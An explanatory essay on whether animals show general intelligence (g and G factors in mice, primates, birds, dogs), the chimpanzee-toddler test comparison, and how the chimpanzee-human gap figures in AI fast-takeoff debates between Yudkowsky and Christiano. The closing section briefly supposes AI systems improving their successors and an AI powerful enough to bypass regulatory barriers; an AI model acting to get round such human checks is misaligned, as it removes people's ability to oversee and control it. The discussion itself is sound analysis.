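# General intelligence in animals and the chimpanzee-human comparison in arguments about AI

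## What is general intelligence, and do other animals have it?

General intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve new problems across many domains. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well on one test tended to do well on others. Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, have since looked for the same pattern in mice, monkeys, birds and dogs.

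These results bear on a common argument about AI. Writers on AI risk often place chimpanzees, humans and future AI systems on one scale of intelligence, and reason from the gap between chimpanzees and humans to a gap between humans and AI. They assume that one scale applies across species, and they leave open what it measures. "Intelligence" can mean individual ability, which is what one animal, person or AI system can do when tested alone. It can also mean collective achievement, which is what a species or group accomplishes with its accumulated knowledge, tools and cooperation.

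### g, G and modules

When many people take many different mental tests, the scores all correlate positively. Someone who is above average at vocabulary, for example, is likely to be above average at mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that summarise many correlated scores with a few underlying variables, called factors (the term here includes principal component analysis, which most animal studies use). A test's loading is the strength of its association with a factor. Human scores yield one factor on which every test has a positive loading. Psychologists call this factor g, and it accounts for about 40% of the variance in people's scores.

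Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the search for such a factor in animals. They use g for the factor extracted from the test scores of individuals of one species, and G for the factor extracted from the average scores of different species. They define general intelligence broadly, as reasoning ability and behavioural flexibility. Both g and G are computed from scores, and either may fail to measure general intelligence in this sense.

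On the rival view, the mind is made of modules, mental mechanisms that each specialise in one kind of problem. Some birds that store food have an excellent memory for places, which need not make them good at anything else. If something interrupts a digging wasp while it measures a hole for its larva, the wasp must start the whole sequence again. If a species had only such mechanisms, and they varied independently from one individual to the next, an animal's score on one test would not help predict its score on another. Burkart and colleagues treat modularity as the null hypothesis and as the likely ancestral state of vertebrate minds.

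The g factor concerns differences between individuals. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) points out that g describes a population sample and does not measure how general any one agent is. A colony of equally clever mice would show no g, however clever they were, because there would be no differences to correlate. Chimpanzees and humans could each show a strong g even if there were no common scale on which to rank the two species, so an argument that ranks species needs G.

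### How much variance a general factor should explain

Suppose an experimenter gives six tests and every pair correlates at r. The correlation matrix then has ones on its diagonal and r everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is 1 + 5r, which is the variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the scores spread most. Six standardised tests have a total variance of 6, so this component explains (1 + 5r)/6 of it. This share is 42% at r = 0.30, 32% at r = 0.185 and 17% at r = 0.

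Even when six tests are completely uncorrelated, the first principal component explains a sixth of the variance. This minimum is higher with fewer tests. For k tests, the component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, where r is the correlation between tests, so three uncorrelated tests give 33%. A stricter model that counts only the variance the tests share would put the general factor's portion at r, which is 18.5% when the principal component of six tests explains 32%.

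Small samples further raise the share of variance that the first component explains. With 20 animals, correlations between unrelated tests scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Principal component analysis looks for the direction of greatest spread, and chance correlations of either sign add to that spread. Six unrelated tests will typically produce a first component of around 30% with 20 animals, against about 21% with 200. Researchers can guard against this with parallel analysis. They generate many sets of random scores with the same number of animals and tests, run the same analysis on each set, and accept the real component only if it explains more variance than the random ones do (commonly, more than 95% of them). An all-positive pattern of loadings can also be informative, even when the percentage is not, because in random data all six loadings share a sign only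 one time in 32.

### Tests on individuals of one species

The best evidence for g in other animals comes from mice. The standard test battery, developed by the neuroscientist Louis Matzel's group, has five learning tasks: coming to fear a cue, acting to avoid something unpleasant, finding a route through a maze, telling odours apart, and navigating in a pool of water. In most of the rodent studies reviewed by Burkart and colleagues, g explains 30 to 40% of the variance in performance. In the largest sample, 241 mice, it explains 38%, and chance inflates the figure very little in a sample of that size.

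Matzel's group also looked for other explanations of this factor. They took 21 further measures of 43 mice, including swimming speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. General activity, physical condition and direct measures of fear did not account for g. Exploration correlated with g, but drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning. In other experiments, g correlated with selective attention and working memory capacity, and training working memory raised g. Among 26 mice, g predicted success at two kinds of reasoning, one of which was inferring by exclusion what an unfamiliar item stood for. But the psychologist Charles Locurto and colleagues tested 60 mice on a different battery of tests and found that the first factor explained only 19.4% of the variance, which they did not count as g. In two later experiments, the same group found 28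 to 34%, but only after dropping the control procedures from the analysis.

Fewer studies have tested monkeys. In 30 rhesus macaques tested on six tasks, the first component explained 48% of the variance, and in an overlapping sample of 53 tested on three of those tasks, it explained 62%. Most of this difference comes from using fewer tasks, since the formula gives an average correlation between tasks of 0.38 for the six and 0.43 for the three. Banerjee and colleagues, in *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. They used a Bayesian model because many scores were missing, and found one general factor with no narrower factors beneath it. Studies of chimpanzees using versions of the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 physical and social tasks, have produced conflicting results.

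The bird samples are even smaller. Two studies of bowerbirds, with 21 and 11 birds, reported first components that explained 27.5% and 44% of the variance, and a study of 16 New Zealand robins reported 34%. Each used six tasks. In samples this small, unrelated tests would give roughly the same percentages, so the percentages alone establish little. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues found that three earlier single-factor studies had 15 pairwise correlations each, of which 8, 6 and 12 respectively were below 0.25. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024) adds pigeons to the positive cases. It also counts most other birds tested so far as similar to mice and humans, with song sparrows as the exception. The song sparrows' scores gave two factors, and some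 tasks did not load on the first, perhaps because the scores were unstable from one year to the next.

Dogs show something similar. In 68 border collies, a hierarchical model with g at the top fitted best, though g explained just 17% of the variation. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) also reports a common factor above several narrower abilities. The paper calls this factor "only a statistical construct" for now, and says it needs outside validation before anyone treats it as a candidate for g.

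Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled the correlations between cognitive measures instead of using the percentages. The average correlation across 555 pairs of measures was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals, and they argue that factor analysis produces spurious results when wrongly applied.

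This result is far from a refutation of the mouse work. In the six-test example, a correlation of 0.185 gives a first component that explains 32% of the variance, and the ends of the confidence interval give 24% and 41%. The 38% from 241 mice, if it came from five equally correlated tests, would need an average correlation of only 0.23. One paper can therefore report a respectable general factor, nearly as large as the human one, where another reports a low average correlation from the same data. The two sides disagree largely about how much correlation should count as general intelligence. The interval excludes zero, so on average animals do show a positive manifold, though a faint one. At r = 0.185, an animal's score on one test predicts about 3% of the variance in its score on another.

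Two sources of error pull that estimate in opposite directions. Noisy tests hide real correlations. If half the variance in each test were noise, a true correlation of 0.37 would show up as 0.185. Small studies exaggerate the correlations they detect. With 20 animals, a correlation must exceed 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation between scores were 0.185, such a study would have about one chance in eight of detecting it, and any significant positive correlation it found would be more than twice the true value. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size requires about 230 animals, and very few experiments outside mouse laboratories use nearly that many.

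### Comparisons across species

The evidence for G comes mainly from primates. Deaner and colleagues (2006) pooled experiments on 24 primate taxa, from lemurs and their relatives to great apes, using nine kinds of laboratory problem, such as reaching around a barrier or learning that a rewarded choice has switched. Burkart and colleagues report that a single G correctly predicted 85% of the species' rankings, and that a follow-up found G rose with brain size. Reader and colleagues (2011) instead counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, tactical deception and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or encased food) in 62 primate species. One factor explained 65% of the variance, and it correlated with the G that Deaner's group had obtained from captive animals. The agreement between two such different methods is the best reason to take G seriously.

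With five measures, 65% of the variance corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56, three times what Poirier and colleagues found. Part of the difference arises because averaging over a species cancels the noise in individual scores, and because a sample that runs from lemurs to apes varies far more than a group of mice. A strong G across species is therefore no evidence that differences between individuals of one species are equally general.

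The measures used by Reader's group also reflect collective achievement more than individual ability. Field reports of tool use or social learning record what members of a population do, including what they have learned from one another, and nobody tested the animals individually. In commentaries published with the article by Burkart and colleagues, the cognitive biologist Ludwig Huber notes that chimpanzees, New Caledonian crows and woodpecker finches, all known for using tools, do not clearly outperform close relatives that rarely use them in experiments. The biologist David Shuker and colleagues suggest that the general factor may be an artefact of group size. Observers of a species that lives in large groups have more animals in view at any moment and see more of every behaviour, so all the rates rise together. Deaner's laboratory data avoid this problem but have an older one, since species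 differ in eyesight, dexterity and motivation, and any of these differences can be mistaken for a difference in intelligence.

The weakest evidence for G comes from studies that give the same tasks to individuals of several species, although this design seems the cleanest. In *A Modular Mind?* (2012), Amici and colleagues analysed the performance of 99 individuals from seven primate species on 17 tasks and found support for neither G nor g. Burkart and colleagues reply that seven species provide only seven data points for G, that individual scores are noisy, and that several of the species are so close in G that their specialisations would mask it. Their reply is reasonable, but it leaves G dependent on compilations of other people's data, as Huber complains, until someone tests a broad range of species directly.

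### Whether the factor is an ability

Shuker and colleagues argue that better data would not settle the matter. They see g as a summary of how test scores vary, and say that inferring a mental trait from it means "confusing the map for the territory". Quite different minds could produce the same positive manifold.

One possible explanation is mutualism, a model that van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. In this model, an infant starts with separate, uncorrelated processes, such as memory, attention and spatial skill. As the child develops, each process helps the others grow. For example, a child with a better memory retains more of what they attend to, and what they learn improves their attention. Individuals who start with an advantage in one process end up ahead in several. By adulthood, scores on tests of these processes all correlate, even though there is no general ability causing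 the correlation.

An older explanation comes from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who showed in 1916 that a positive manifold will appear if each test draws on several mental functions and each function serves several tests. In another of the commentaries, the cognitive scientist Franck Ramus applies this reasoning to genes. One gene typically affects several brain functions, so even a wholly modular mind would show g, and species whose genes had diverged would show G. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch make the testable prediction that most species should show a g factor, whether or not they have general intelligence, because harmful mutations tend to damage several abilities at once. Such mutations could explain g but not G, so the two factors may have unrelated causes.

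Burkart and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They cite mutualism and find it compatible with their view, since large brains mature slowly and leave more time for mental processes to help one another. That seems right, but it makes g a product of development rather than a capacity that an animal has more or less of from the start. Against the modular explanation, they argue that separately evolved modules should not correlate to form a stable G, and that G should not correlate with brain size, because complex specialised skills need very little brain tissue. Ramus argues that the modules would correlate anyway because they are built from shared parts.

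Correlations among test scores cannot show which of these accounts is right, but evidence from outside the test battery might, and Burkart and colleagues emphasize this evidence. They ask whether g correlates with attention and working memory, whether training one raises the other, whether g predicts success on unusually hard problems, and whether it matters in an animal's life. In mice, the answer to the first three questions is yes. By 2017, hardly anyone had tested these questions within primate species, although across species G correlates strongly with an independent measure of self-control.

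The last test is the hardest, and Locurto regards it as decisive, because human g predicts schooling, employment and health, while the mouse results link test scores only to other test scores. Findings from wild animals are mixed. General performance was associated with mating success in one of the two bowerbird studies but not in the other. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022) reports that, in a wild bird species, individuals with higher general performance were less successful at fledging young, while *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023) connects cognition with survival. Animals that put more effort into learning may do worse at other things, such as staying vigilant, so a negative result is only weak evidence against g.

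Differences in how quickly individuals learn associations could also explain much of the evidence for g in animals. Most of the test batteries consist of tasks that an animal solves by learning which cue brings a reward, so an individual that forms associations quickly will do well on all of them and appear generally intelligent. Van Horik and colleagues explored this idea with up to 187 pheasants on four colour discrimination tasks, and they consider associative learning a plausible source of the single factors that others report. Fast associative learning is a general ability of a sort, but it falls well short of reasoning. Among the studies that Burkart and colleagues review, only those on mice and rats link g to reasoning.

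If some animals do have general intelligence, its evolution needs explaining, because modules seem more advantageous. A module provides a useful skill ready-made, whereas a general ability requires brain tissue that uses a lot of energy, slows growth, and helps only if the animal learns something useful. Burkart and colleagues propose that social learning can outweigh these disadvantages. A young animal that follows its mother and handles what she handles acquires survival skills more reliably than one that must find everything out for itself, so large brains are more likely to evolve in species with many chances to learn from others. Across primates, social learning does increase with G. On this account, individual ability and collective achievement are less separate than they seem, since what an animal can do when tested alone depends partly on what it could learn from others while growing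 up.

Octopuses are hard to explain if intelligence depends on social learning. The biologist Kay Holekamp and the computer scientist Risto Miikkulainen point out that most octopuses live alone, die young and have many predators, yet they use tools, play and recognise individual people. Holekamp and Miikkulainen prefer the explanation that unpredictable surroundings favour flexible behaviour directly, whether or not an animal has others to learn from. The psychologist Ruben Arslan and colleagues suggest testing this by searching for g in both solitary and social species, with samples large enough that failing to find it would be evidence of its absence.

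## Is the difference between humans and chimpanzees one of general intelligence?

Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago. Writers on AI risk often infer that larger brains gave humans more of the same intelligence that chimpanzees have. If humans have more general intelligence, they should beat chimpanzees at every kind of mental task. If they instead evolved a particular skill, such as learning from one another, they should be far ahead on tasks that use it and about level on the rest.

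### Brain size and organisation

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) estimates that the human and chimpanzee lineages split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, while *Evolutionary signatures in deep white matter architecture* (2026) gives 7 to 8 million.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected share of them is in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), a study she directed, found that the prefrontal cortex holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike, although many people credit human planning to an enlargement of this region. The human total does stand out, at about 16 billion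 cortical neurons, compared with 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees.

By these figures, the human cortex has about two and a half times as many neurons as the chimpanzee cortex. Counts vary by about the same factor among humans. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) cites one study in which they ranged from 10 to 25 billion. Some of that range must be measurement error, but nobody supposes that the people with the lowest counts thought like chimpanzees.

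Brains with the same proportions can still differ in their wiring. In *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025) used MRI scans of 30 humans, 23 chimpanzees and 8 macaques to trace 18 bundles of nerve fibres that all three species share. They described each point on the cortex by how strongly it connects to each bundle, then searched the other species' brains for the point with the most similar profile. Some human areas, particularly in the temporal and parietal lobes (towards the side and back of the brain), had no good match in chimpanzees. In human brain-imaging studies, these areas tend to be active during language and social tasks.

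One of the largest differences involved the arcuate fascicle, the main fibre tract for language. Bryant and colleagues found that it reaches the middle of the temporal lobe in humans, but they found no such connection at the best-matching points in chimpanzees. *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees* (2025) used high-resolution post-mortem brain scans and did find a direct connection there, though it was weaker than in humans. Evolution therefore seems to have strengthened an existing pathway. This is compatible with Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts, but it means "scaled-up" describes the number and distribution of neurons better than it describes their connections.

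### Chimpanzees and toddlers on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the 16 tasks of the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. A human experimenter tested each participant individually, for three to five hours in total. The physical tasks included tracking a reward as the experimenter moved its container, judging which of two quantities was larger, and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, following a gesture to hidden food, and learning a solution by watching a demonstration.

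The battery groups these tasks into six scales. The average percentages of correct responses were:

| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (understanding others' goals and perceptions) | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the physical scales, but children averaged 74% on the social scales and chimpanzees 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that the results did not support the view that humans differ only in general intelligence. The results are also hard to explain by neuron counts, because orangutans have more cortical neurons than chimpanzees, yet they did worse on the physical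 tasks and no better on the social ones. The orangutans were younger on average, but they still did worse on the physical tasks when the two species were matched for age.

The contrast between physical and social tasks depends heavily on two of the 16 tasks. Social learning is a single task with three trials, but it makes up a third of the social average. Without it, the children's social lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie on causality depends on a single trial in which participants had to use a stick as a tool. In that trial, 74% of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with only 23% of children. Children did better on the other three causality tasks, such as working out from a noise which container held the reward. Without the tool-use trial, children also lead on the physical scales, by about 5 points, though this is still much smaller than their social lead.

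Guessing also makes the physical gap look smaller. On a task with two options, a participant who understands nothing gets half the answers right, so only the top half of the scale separates good performers from bad ones. Participants could succeed by chance on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

The battery may not be sensitive enough to detect large differences in general ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012) found that baboons and macaques, whose brains are much smaller than those of apes, did about as well as apes on most of it. Either brain size matters little for these tasks, or the tasks are too easy or too noisy to show its effect. In both cases, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers on the physical scales is weak evidence of how similar their general abilities are.

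The tie is even weaker evidence about adults. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, so the informative result is that these children are already well ahead socially. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development still to come. Human adults far surpass chimpanzees at physical reasoning too, and this has at least two possible explanations. Herrmann and colleagues propose that early social skills let children absorb what their culture knows, including number systems and ways of describing space. Alternatively, general ability might keep growing for longer in humans than in chimpanzees. A test at a single age cannot distinguish between these explanations.

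Humans also designed and ran the tests, which may have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that the children were shyer than the apes during the tests, and that earlier studies with the same social tasks found that using human rather than ape partners had no significant effect. They also note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. This shows that skill at reading people can come from a history of living with them, without greater ability in other areas.

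### Do apes have a g?

A species difference in general intelligence would be easier to interpret if chimpanzees had a general factor like the human one. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities* (2010) looked for the factors behind 15 tasks in 106 chimpanzees and 105 children. Both species had a factor for spatial tasks. Chimpanzees had one other factor, which covered both physical and social tasks but was not general, because spatial tasks had their own factor. Children had separate factors for physical and social tasks, so their social skills vary somewhat independently of their physical ones, as one would expect if humans had evolved a social specialisation.

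Hopkins, Russell and Schaeffer (2014), in *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable*, gave 99 captive chimpanzees 13 tasks from a modified version of the battery. The first component explained 23.6% of the variance. It would typically explain about 13% if the tasks were unrelated and the sample were the same size, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If all the tasks were equally correlated, 23.6% would correspond to a correlation of 0.17 between any two of them, close to the average that Poirier and colleagues found across animal studies. Chimpanzees seem to have a general factor about as weak as that of other animals.

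About 54% of the variance in this component was heritable, meaning it was associated with genetic differences among the chimpanzees. Newspapers reported that genes largely determine chimpanzee intelligence. Language Log's *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly* objects that this is half the variance of a component that explains a quarter of the variance in scores. This is a fair criticism of the headlines but a slightly harsh one of the study, since part of the remaining variance is measurement error. However, a component can be heritable without being general, and a narrower component in the same analysis was also significantly heritable. The better evidence for generality is that some of the same genes appeared to influence different abilities, but this is also compatible with a modular mind whose parts share genes, as Ramus argued about g in general.

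Repeated testing shows apes' abilities more clearly because it separates lasting differences between individuals from day-to-day variation. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, tested 43 apes on five tasks every two weeks for a year and a half. Once they removed measurement error, stable differences between individuals accounted for more than 75% of the remaining variance on each task. Several of these stable abilities also correlated with one another.

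In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026), Bohn, Völter and colleagues gave six tasks to 48 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans over another year and a half, then combined the scores with the same animals' results on other tasks. Scores on nonsocial tasks, such as those involving quantities and inference, had substantial positive correlations with each other. Scores on social tasks correlated neither with the nonsocial scores nor with each other. For example, an ape that was good at following a person's gaze was no more likely than others to be good at understanding communicative cues.

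If this holds in larger samples, apes have something like a general factor for nonsocial problems, but their abilities do not all correlate positively with one another. A sample of 48 could easily miss weak correlations, but the result undermines any simple reading of the Hopkins component as g. *Age, adrenal steroids, and cognitive functioning in captive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* describes a test battery with nine physical tasks and only three social ones. The first component of such a battery would mostly reflect nonsocial abilities, which Bohn's group found to be correlated.

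Studies of executive functions, the abilities that keep thought and behaviour directed at a goal, are less conclusive. Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022), in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, used nine tasks to test working memory, self-restraint and switching attention. Most correlations between tasks were positive among the 185 children but not among the 55 chimpanzees. With so few chimpanzees, chance could have hidden modest correlations, and the researchers could not tell whether one, two or three factors fitted best in either species.

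### Whether the gap between species follows g

Even if both species had a clear g, the difference between them might come from something else. In 2017, in another commentary on the article by Burkart and colleagues, Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues tested whether the difference was in g. They compared each task's g loading, which is how well the task measures g, with the children's lead over chimpanzees on that task. If the species differ in g, the lead should be largest on the tasks with the highest loadings. They reported that it was, but the correlation came close to one only when three tasks were left in the analysis.

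Three points often lie near a straight line by chance. If loadings and leads were unrelated and both were normally distributed, a correlation based on three tasks would still exceed 0.9 about 14% of the time, and fall below −0.9 just as often. It would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Removing tasks also creates many chances to arrive at a favourable set, since a battery of 16 tasks contains 560 sets of three.

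Using more tasks would not entirely solve the problem. If most participants guess on a task, their scores are mostly noise, so the task has a low g loading and shows little difference between the species. A task that measures performance more reliably will tend to have both a higher loading and a larger gap. Loadings and gaps can therefore rise together even if the gap comes from some narrow skill unrelated to g.

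The later ape results also suggest that the difference is not one of general intelligence. The children's largest leads include social learning, gaze following and understanding communicative cues. If social tasks barely correlate with anything else in apes, they should have low loadings on an ape g, so children would be furthest ahead on some of the tasks that measure it worst. These tasks might have higher loadings on a human g, but then the answer would depend on which species' g was used.

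### Culture, language and reasoning about relations

The best remaining case for a general difference comes from executive functions, such as controlling attention and restraining impulses, which could help with almost any difficult problem. Völter and colleagues cite studies in which young children outperform great apes at both, and Herrmann and colleagues also found that children were better at restraint than either ape species. In all three species, individuals with more restraint scored better on physical tasks but not on social ones. Restraint is therefore a plausible source of broad human advantages, but it does not explain why the toddlers' advantage was mainly social.

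The psychologist Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, explains human distinctiveness by people's ability and desire to share goals and attention with others. This sharing makes teaching and close cooperation possible, and so supports cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it learned from the last. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts even more weight on accumulated knowledge, and argues that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to large, connected populations that preserve and combine what people discover. On either account, the gap in collective achievement can be enormous even if the gap in individual ability was once modest. Culture also widens the individual gap, because a person who has learned to use written numbers can solve problems alone that no untaught person could.

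Chimpanzees have some of the abilities that cumulative culture requires. Some researchers hold that apes cannot copy know-how, and that each animal reinvents its group's techniques after others draw its attention to the right place or object. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a puzzle box at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, insert the ball, and push the drawer shut. None of 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill after watching successful chimpanzees.

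The 14 chimpanzees did not learn the technique easily. Each had watched at least nine successful attempts, and one chimpanzee that never learned had watched 406. None improved on the technique, and such improvement is what makes culture cumulative. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) reports that bumblebees can also copy behaviour they could not invent. This ability therefore requires neither a large brain nor much general intelligence, and it is clearly not enough to produce a technological society. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* (2025) describes human and animal culture as differing mainly in how faithfully individuals copy and how often they invent and spread new behaviour. These differences can compound. A group that loses techniques as fast as its members invent them accumulates nothing, but a group that copies slightly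 better may keep enough to build on.

Language would greatly improve copying, because a speaker can explain why a step matters or describe something that is not there. It may also change how people think alone. Völter and colleagues raise the possibility that language improves several kinds of mental control together, which would make those abilities correlate. If so, part of human g could result from language. The toddler comparison cannot rule out an effect of language, because even the two-and-a-half-year-olds had been talking for about a year.

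Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed in 2008 that the crucial difference is the ability to reason about relations. An animal can learn that two objects look alike, but people can also see that the relation between a key and a lock resembles the relation between a password and an account, although the objects look nothing alike. They argued that the same ability lets people reason about causes they cannot observe, such as gravity or another person's beliefs. Such an ability would help with both physical and social problems, and is close to what most people mean by general intelligence.

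This fits a detail of the toddler results that the cultural explanation accounts for less well. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children could have led on both the social tasks and most of the causality tasks because they understood hidden causes better in general. They suggest that this understanding may have evolved for dealing with other people and only later spread to physical problems. But a better understanding of hidden causes does not obviously explain the largest gap, which was on the social-learning task, where the demonstrator showed participants what to do.

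Recent experiments show that chimpanzees reason better than many accounts of human uniqueness assumed. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) hid food in one of several containers and gave chimpanzees a clue to its location. After each animal chose, they gave it a second clue pointing to a different container and let it choose again. Some clues were strong, such as seeing the food in a container, and others were weak, such as hearing something rattle inside. Chimpanzees tended to keep their first choice when the new evidence was weaker and to change it when the new evidence was stronger.

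Chimpanzees could also discount evidence that turned out to be misleading. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes how a chimpanzee that heard a rattle in a box would favour that box until the experimenter took out a stone, and would then switch to another. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds* reports five experiments, with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the animals represent and weigh evidence explicitly, which makes it harder to claim that only humans reflect on their reasons. But the experiments did not require analogies between unlike things, so the narrower claim by Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli could still be right. Schleihauf suggests that people are distinctive in asking one another for reasons and improving their beliefs through discussion.

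## Does human evolution show that AI could improve suddenly?

The differences between human and chimpanzee minds evolved within a few million years, which is fast by the standards of evolution. Some writers on AI risk see this as evidence that AI could undergo a fast takeoff, a rise from modest to overwhelming ability too quick for society to adjust to. Their argument has six steps:

1. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, with few known differences in design.
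2. Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees.
3. So a modest increase in brain size, or a small change in design, can make a vast difference to what a species achieves.
4. AI works in a similar way, with computing power in place of brain size.
5. Developers can triple the computing power behind an AI system, or change its design, within months.
6. So AI could undergo a fast takeoff.

The argument relies on a change in individual brain size to explain the achievements that most set humans apart, but those achievements, such as landing on the Moon, are collective. If they come mainly from accumulated knowledge, the change in the brain may have contributed much less to them than the argument requires. AI might also improve differently, because companies do not develop it the way natural selection produced brains.

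### Brain size and design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known advocate of the argument, but he puts little weight on brain size. Yudkowsky (2013) writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the difference in size "tells us very little", because most of the differences between the species are almost certainly in the brain's algorithms, the procedures by which it learns and reasons. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so he argues that humans would have evolved much faster if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce them.

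Yudkowsky draws two conclusions from brain size. One is that greater intelligence does not always require exponentially more hardware, since several million years of better algorithms needed a brain only about four times as large. The other is that better algorithms made larger brains more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, more efficient algorithms would have led to a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have continued to improve survival and reproduction. This is a good reason to doubt that the benefits of intelligence had run out by the time of the chimpanzee, but as Yudkowsky acknowledges, it does not show how much intelligence a larger brain adds.

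In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the comparison, and Yudkowsky argued from the design of brains. Natural selection adds genes gradually, and humans differ from chimpanzees by relatively few of them. Yet humans can do nuclear physics, metallurgy and many other things that never affected their ancestors' survival. Yudkowsky infers that some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain makes it capable in many fields at once. He describes this as a small change in design that produces "a lump of capability".

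The existence of humans shows that such designs are possible, but not how much of the "lump" lies in the individual brain. A small change that let people learn more from one another could eventually have opened up the same fields through culture. It is also uncertain whether the change was small, since researchers are still finding differences in wiring between human and chimpanzee brains.

### What natural selection favoured

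In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains the leap differently. He argues that natural selection gradually improves whatever helps animals reproduce, while other abilities can change abruptly as a side effect. Selection never favoured chimpanzees for their ability to build a technological civilisation, so unsurprisingly they are useless at it. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who benefit little from passing on knowledge, even when their descendants benefit enormously.

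A student who has spent years on physics may similarly pick up a new branch of mathematics in a few weeks. Someone who tested the student only on that branch would see a sudden jump in ability, although the student had been improving steadily.

AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every step. Christiano therefore expects AI's usefulness to increase much more smoothly than usefulness did in human evolution. He expects that before anyone builds an AI with overwhelming abilities, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely useful. AI would still go through a "chimpanzee stage", but at that stage it would already have much of the economic value of the AI that followed.

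Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. He defines it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether very powerful AI will visibly change the economy before overwhelmingly powerful AI arrives, and less about whether AI will transform the world quickly.

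Yudkowsky replies that Christiano has given a reason to doubt the comparison with evolution but no independent reason to expect smooth progress. He denies that a system with 95% of the technology should have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of human brains, but they do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Similarly, no earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. The Amazon example is weak because a company's value depends on beating its competitors, so a rival with most of the same ideas might sell books almost as well and still go bankrupt.

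His comparison with a nuclear reactor is better. In a chain reaction, each neutron releases others, and the multiplication factor is the average number of these that continue the reaction. The reaction dies out at a factor of 0.999 but grows exponentially at 1.001. If AI systems improve their successors, a small gain in ability could similarly make improvements build on one another instead of petering out. But this argument rests on feedback and doesn't depend on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans.

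Yudkowsky also doubts that people would see any warning in economic output. He argues that regulation and slow adoption could keep even very capable AI from affecting the economy much, so growth might stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to bypass those barriers. If he is right, normal economic growth is poor evidence that AI is progressing slowly.

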